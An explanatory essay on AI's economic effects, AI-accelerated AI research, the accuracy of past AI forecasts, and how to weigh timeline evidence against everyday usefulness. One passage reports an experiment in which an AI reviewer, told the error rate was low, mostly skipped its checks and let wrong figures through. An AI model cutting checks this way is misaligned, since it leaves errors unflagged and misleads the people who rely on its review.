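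Some work may also be much harder to speed up. The economist Daron Acemoglu distinguishes "easy" tasks, where success is clear and the link between action and result is simple, from "hard" ones that depend on context. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* illustrates his argument with copywriters, who make up about 0.17% of the US workforce, and health workers, who make up about 13%. AI could transform copywriting without visibly changing national output. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that firms may be slow to use AI even where it works, because they don't yet trust it to act alone.

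The other main reason is that firms have to reorganise their work. The economic historian Paul David described an earlier case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories that replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor gained little because they kept the same layout of shafts and belts. The larger gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work.

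Reorganisation can make measured productivity fall at first. If a firm has 100 employees and five spend a year redesigning its processes for AI, the firm may produce 5% less that year. Statisticians count the hours those five worked but not the better processes they created. If the new processes then raise output by 10%, the gain appears in the statistics a year or more after the work that made it possible. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the "productivity J-curve".

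Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* is consistent with this account. Employees report gains mostly on individual tasks and less effect on how the wider workplace runs. They report larger gains where AI fits well into existing systems.

But a technology that never becomes very useful would also have little effect on national figures today, so the lag isn't evidence that large gains are coming. The argument would be stronger if firms that had reorganised around AI clearly outperformed similar firms that had only bought subscriptions. It would be weaker if they didn't, or if productivity growth stayed ordinary long after most employees had started using AI every day.

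### Could a useful technology still cause a financial crash?

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread. It also said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

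The borrowing could grow much larger. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages about 3.6% of US GDP a year, a larger share than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly pay for it through debt structures that hide the risks.

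Investors can lose money on a service that customers value. For example, a company might borrow $10 billion for a data centre and owe its lenders $2 billion a year. If customers like the service but it earns only $1 billion a year after running costs, the company goes bankrupt. The original investors lose heavily, but a new owner could buy the data centre for $4 billion and earn a return of 25% a year from the same customers, who may hardly notice the change.

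The IMF (2026) asks whether AI is a short-lived investment bubble or a lasting productivity boom like the information technology revolution of the 1990s. The 1990s had both a bubble and a productivity boom. Baker, in *What the AI Bubble Means for the Economy*, compares today's share prices with those of the late-1990s technology bubble. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. Information technology was already raising American productivity at the time, and the later crash in technology shares did not prove Krugman right.

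A crash could still do real harm, including to AI. In the Fed's model, an end to the data-centre boom and the loss of AI share-price gains would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the next, without causing a recession. However, Furman says the model handles the financial system poorly, among other things, and the Bank of England sees the danger there. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s stayed useful for decades, so an AI crash might leave less of lasting use.

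### How much AI helps to build AI

AI companies use their own tools far more intensively than most firms do. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way for the public to track how much AI contributes to building its own successors.

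According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "led" a task, one level below full autonomy, when it did most of the work from broad instructions while a person supervised. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

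The 26% figure has three weaknesses as a measure of usefulness. The grader and the model that did the work were both Claude, so they may share blind spots. A fixed threshold can also make gradual progress look sudden, because many tasks may move from just below "led" to just above it at about the same time. And even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how much faster the research went. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly concedes that an eightfold increase in the amount of code the company's engineers produce with AI "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain.

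METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models comes closer to measuring the effect on research. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

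If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates, Anthropic's pace would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the increase. However, the index measures performance on well-specified tasks, which may be easier to improve than performance on the messy problems that make up much of people's work.

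METR said Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Outsiders might suspect the opposite, that Anthropic had exaggerated its progress before selling shares to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

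Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If computing power keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling software progress without extra computing power for experiments takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

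Cotra's own range is a speedup of four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A tenfold speedup would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup of about 12 times, but this adds only modest support. In May, METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

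## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and domain experts estimated the chances of future events, including some in AI. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The domain experts gave 8.6%. AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

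Progress in mathematics also surprised the experts on the LEAP panel. In 2025 they gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. In September 2026 AI solved the first, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems.

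### How to score a surprise

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecasters | Event | Probability | Brier score |
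|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 0% would give them a worse expected score of 0.20.

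All three scores in the table are poor, but two surprises are too few to tell whether a forecaster is well calibrated. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, so some unlikely events should happen. If someone correctly gives 2.3% to each of 50 unrelated events, there is a 69% chance that at least one will occur (1 − 0.977⁵⁰). To judge the forecaster, we would need to see the other 49 results too. Both surprises were about mathematics, so they may reflect one mistake about how quickly AI would learn it.

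Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes cautious forecasters look worse than they are. If a panel correctly gives ten unrelated events a 20% chance each of happening by 2030, and one happens in 2026, that is the only forecast anyone can score so far. Its Brier score is 0.64, where lower is better. If one more event happens by 2030 and the other eight don't, the panel's average score will be 0.16.

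Even so, bad luck doesn't explain the misses in mathematics very convincingly, because so many people erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he gave this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

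### What forecasters expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most expected rapid progress. Half thought that HLMI, or machines that can do every task, would arrive by 2030, and 90% thought it would arrive by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
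|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
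| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were very accurate for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure. AI Digest had given respondents a starting point of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

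Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores for the median estimates are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% each time.

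People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts but were slightly less accurate than people with longer timelines, though the difference was not significant. Epoch AI points out that people can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks leave out much of what HLMI requires. The survey also included few real sceptics. About four in five of those with "long" timelines expected HLMI in the 2030s, so the results provide little evidence about people who think it will take 50 years.

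Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with events up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What leaders promised within six months typically took six to 18 months, as with Dario Amodei's forecast about code. This conclusion suits Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also publishes his own errors. For example, he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September.

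He blames two mistakes. He had expected the rapid progress of 2024 to slow partly back to its older trend, and it didn't. He also hadn't appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

### Time horizons

Many recent forecasts use METR's time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

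P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

According to a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8. With that value, the formula gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

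Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. METR's tasks are also self-contained, have clear measures of success and require no knowledge of a particular company, so the horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours. METR's human testers are more like new employees than people who already know a project.

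In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months left in the year, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, close to the experts' median.

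By June, METR had trouble finding hard enough tasks. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks but could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

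If the working week refers to the 50% horizon, which METR usually highlights, it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast of the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly 7 hours, about twice what the panel expected. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of the 50% horizon looks better than it did in March, because it included a one-in-five chance of a horizon longer than about 40 hours.

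These long horizons are much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

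The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the line on METR's chart have to assume that future doublings in task length will be about as hard as past ones.

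### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the best-known forecasters who expect AGI soon. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, in which AI assistants became common. Williams thinks the scenario has proved surprisingly accurate. Some of it was too cautious. Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a Meta system ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. A detailed scenario is hard to score fairly, because readers may remember the correct parts and overlook the mistakes.

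In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. They presented this as the most likely sequence of events, but their median dates were later. Kokotajlo has since revised his forecasts several times, partly using different milestones. One is an "automated coder", which is good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Another is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without it.

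| Date | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence during 2027, as the most likely scenario |
| Around January 2026 | Even chance of an automated coder by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Even chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

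*AI 2027* was too optimistic about the first few months. It implied a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. A reader who replied to tdo's post pointed out that one of its curves had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would come close. The reader was right, since the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

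Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they estimated that progress on the measures they could check was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data arrived. At 65% of the original pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

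Kokotajlo then moved his dates earlier as models improved. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave two reasons. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The second change was a judgment call, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. Their dates moved only slightly.

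Newspapers and websites have sometimes reported outdated forecasts. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented Kokotajlo's January revision as his current view, although he had since moved his forecast to earlier dates twice, in April and August.

The main reason for the November revision was METR's study of research at Anthropic. The models' annual improvement on the index METR used had risen from about 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also estimated the effect of AI at 1.7 times in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of their models, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by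 November.

The new forecast therefore depends heavily on a redacted report in which METR prefaced its 80% figure with "We guess". Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their simpler methods mostly put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, so a somewhat smaller acceleration could delay it past 2027.

Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but a person's past revisions don't show whether the latest date is right. None of Kokotajlo's dates for these milestones has arrived yet, so we can only judge his forecasts of the path so far. He described that path well, but the pace he predicted for 2025 was too fast.

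### Gary Marcus and other sceptics

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods. In March 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. AI based on deep learning has since improved enormously, so the title now looks wrong. The essay's concern about reliability has held up better, but Marcus gave no score or date by which to test it.

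Marcus was more clearly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress that AI made in the following year. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

Marcus did better with his predictions for 2025 that AGI would not arrive and that agents would remain unreliable. AGI did not arrive by any demanding definition, and Andrej Karpathy's complaints about agents that October were consistent with the second prediction. But few forecasters had expected AGI by the end of 2025, so Marcus deserves only modest credit for ruling it out.

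More recently, he has pointed out that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities without breaking from the existing trend, according to Voss. That is a fair reply to people who treat Astra as a sudden leap to AGI, but a weaker one to forecasters such as Kokotajlo, who expect dramatic results partly because they extend that trend.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. He also writes that superintelligence does not exist yet but presumably will eventually.

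Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI hardware, made a more precise sceptical forecast in December 2025. He predicted that AI progress would stall by 2027 because each new generation of chips was bringing smaller gains for the extra power it used. Voss reports his figures that one generation tripled performance for 1.7 times the power, while the next multiplied performance by 2.5 for the same increase in power. Performance per unit of power therefore rose 1.8-fold and then only 1.5-fold. Results from 2026 count against a stall so far, since models kept improving rapidly and METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated.

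Sceptics and most other forecasters were right about the wider economy. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of it would probably continue much as normal for a while, and he notes that AI has still not had large effects on GDP or employment. A forecast of mass unemployment based on the mathematics results would have been wrong.

### Do models become useful more slowly than they become impressive?

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, has suggested that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thought the AI Digest survey largely supported this view, because respondents predicted benchmark results well but had mixed success predicting AI's effects on the world.

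Revenue is the clearest evidence against Patel's view. The AI Digest respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, yet companies earned almost twice as much as the respondents had forecast. Revenue also beat forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd reports that they reached $100 billion in July. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September. With the roughly $50 billion now reported for OpenAI, the total would exceed the forecast unless Anthropic's way of counting sales inflated its figure by more than half.

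*AI 2027* predicted faster progress on time horizons in 2025 than models achieved, but it underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about 1.7 times that.

Tests on real work support Patel more. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. METR's November tests also included work that depends on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

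Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most direct comparison between METR's measure and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. He extends METR's measure to newer models and estimates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

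The gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference between benchmarks and everyday work, but its size is very uncertain. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and he left out Anthropic because it has not published comparable data. Critics have also objected that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks people give an agent are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its measured horizon could therefore be very short even if it is good at the possible ones.

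Customers may also pay for agents that fail often. If a task would take $100 of an engineer's time, and running an agent and checking its work costs $15, an agent that succeeds half the time saves $35 per task on average (0.5 × $100 − $15). At an 80% success rate, it would save $65. Revenue can therefore grow quickly long before agents are reliable, provided that mistakes are cheap to detect.

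## How to weigh scepticism about AGI against evidence of usefulness

An agent that fails half the time may be worth paying for, but its failures are also a reason to doubt that AGI is close. The same evidence can matter much more to a buyer than to a forecaster, or the other way round. Rough numbers help show how much it should matter to each.

### Updating a forecast of AGI

A forecaster can start with a probability, known as a prior, and adjust it as evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence counts. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

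new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2039, so her odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. She then considers three pieces of evidence in turn. All the percentages are invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if AGI arrives by 2039 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Her forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
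| An executive announces that AGI is near | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Practitioners doubt it | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 18% |
| AI tools prove useful at work | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 21% |

Her final odds are 0.25 × 1.2 × 0.75 × 1.19, or about 0.27. That is a probability of 21%, up one percentage point from where she started.

The announcement is weak evidence because executives have commercial reasons to make it whether or not it is true. Practitioners' doubts are also weak evidence, because skilled users are much better at judging today's tools than at predicting when AGI will arrive. The tools' usefulness adds little because a tool can be useful decades before AGI, as expert systems were. The likelihood ratio for usefulness is still slightly above 1, because we would almost certainly see useful tools on the way to AGI.

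With the same numbers, silence would be more informative than an announcement. If executives would announce AGI 90% of the time when it is coming and 75% of the time when it isn't, they would stay silent 10% and 25% of the time, respectively. The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.4, which would cut the forecast from 20% to 9%.

Evidence moves the forecast a long way only if it is much more likely in one case than in the other. For example, independent testers might give an AI system several months of unfamiliar work in 20 occupations and find that it did all of it well without help. If that had a 60% chance of happening by 2030 with AGI on the way and a 12% chance otherwise, the ratio would be 5 and the forecast would rise from 20% to 56%. Alternatively, models in 2034 might still keep nothing they learned from one day to the next. If that had a 10% chance with AGI due by 2039 and a 40% chance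 otherwise, the forecast would fall from 20% to 6%.

A person's prior usually affects their estimate more than any announcement does. With the same three pieces of evidence, someone who started at 5% would still be at about 5%, and someone who started at 50% would reach only 52%. Published forecasts offer very different starting points. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, while superforecasters in 2022 gave the same milestone a 25% chance by 2048.

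The typical expert on the LEAP panel gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, the same as our forecaster's prior. But anyone who starts from that figure and updates on announcements and trials the panellists already knew about when they answered would be counting that evidence twice.

### Evidence with a shared cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose one company launches an impressive model and ten executives then announce that AGI is near. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 for each announcement would raise the forecast from 20% to 61%. If all ten executives are reacting to the same launch, and would have done so whether or not AGI was coming, the last nine announcements add nothing and the forecast should rise only to 23%.

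Sceptics can make the same mistake. If ten practitioners doubt AGI because they all read about the same METR trial, their opinions are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent would cut the forecast from 20% to about 1%.

The remedy is to ask how likely the second piece of evidence was once we knew about the first. Even the three pieces of evidence in the table overlap, because a better model both makes tools more useful and leads executives to talk about AGI. The combined ratio for the announcement and the usefulness evidence should therefore be somewhat below 1.2 × 1.19, or 1.43.

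### Deciding whether to use a tool

Now suppose an accountant writes a report that takes 60 minutes by hand. She needs 25 minutes to request an AI draft and check it. If the draft fails her check, she writes the report by hand after all. When a draft has a probability p of passing, her expected time in minutes is:

25 + (1 − p) × 60

At a 70% success rate this comes to 43 minutes, a saving of 17. She breaks even at 60 minutes, which corresponds to a success rate of 25/60, or about 42%, and neither result depends on AGI timelines.

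OpenAI researchers made a similar calculation for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert about seven hours on average. They considered an expert who tries a model, reviews its work and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-5. The expert needed 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 to review a draft, which GPT-5 produced in about 4.5 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the expected time per task is 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

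OpenAI announced that leading models could do these tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts, a figure that counts only the model's own time. Even if every draft were good enough, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing it, so the work could go at most 3.56 times as fast. The same limit applies to models newer than GPT-5 unless people can check their work more quickly or safely stop checking it.

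Some errors also get past the check. To allow for them, Lijo divides the time saved per task by the number of extra undetected errors per task. If the accountant's AI-assisted reports contain three more undetected errors per hundred than her handwritten ones, the result is 17 / 0.03, or 567 minutes. The tool is worth using only if a missed error takes less than about nine and a half hours to fix. It may therefore be acceptable for an internal summary but not for a tax return.

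Lijo applies the same measure to an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some advice on using it finished in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. The tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes.

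Hype can make a tool less useful by persuading people to check less. In an experiment, Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When given the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When told the rate was 3%, it mostly skipped the checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may respond differently, but a manager who believes AGI has arrived could easily make the same mistake.

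A company that wants to stop checking AI-written drafts needs evidence from its own tasks. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts contain an error, it would have to check about 300 in a row and find no errors.

### Decisions that do depend on timelines

Some choices take years to pay off, so the buyer can't judge them on today's results alone.

The value of training for a job depends on when employers will use AI to do that job, which could be well before or after AGI. Suppose a course costs $60,000, including lost wages, and adds $10,000 a year to the student's pay. It takes six years to recover the cost, so if AI takes over the work after four, the student loses $20,000. In his July keynote, Narayanan described people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to replace their skills within a few years and are trying to get rich first. He argued that if AI amplifies people's abilities instead,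 they will have missed the best time in history to build skills. Someone who took Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 and gave up on radiology would have missed a decade of strong demand.

A long contract risks tying a company to an outdated tool. Suppose an AI service costs $100,000 a year, or $80,000 a year for a customer who signs for five years. A company that will want to switch after three years would pay $300,000 on annual terms but $400,000 for all five years of the long contract. To choose between them, the company needs to forecast how fast the tools will improve, but it doesn't need to forecast AGI.

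Infrastructure lasts much longer than chips. If demand for AI arrives ten years later than a builder expected, the chips in a data centre will be obsolete, but the power lines may still be useful. An investor who is unsure when demand will arrive could build the site and its power supply first and buy the chips in stages.

Lawmakers also have to act before they know whether or when AGI will arrive. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, notes that the argument Narayanan makes with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor does not apply to laws against harms that AI causes now, such as deepfakes and misinformation. The case for banning AI-generated sexual images of real people does not depend on when AGI arrives. But a law that takes effect only when AI can automate AI research is much more useful if that might happen within five years than if it is 50 years away.

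### Where usefulness and timelines meet

Usefulness in AI research is much stronger evidence about timelines than usefulness in accounting. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems. Those systems amount to a larger and more skilled research workforce, which makes the next advance sooner. An "intelligence explosion" would compress years of progress into months or less.

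Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends partly on r, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2), so the same computers can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. This gain is larger than the doubling in effort that produced it, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient and the process slows down. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed the process, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

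Several things could hinder an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be very hard to automate. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They think productivity gains from automating AI research have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

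Evidence about AI research can therefore have a much larger likelihood ratio. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a finding had a 50% chance if AGI arrives by 2039 and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of 2.5 would raise our forecaster's probability of AGI by 2039 from 20% to 38%.

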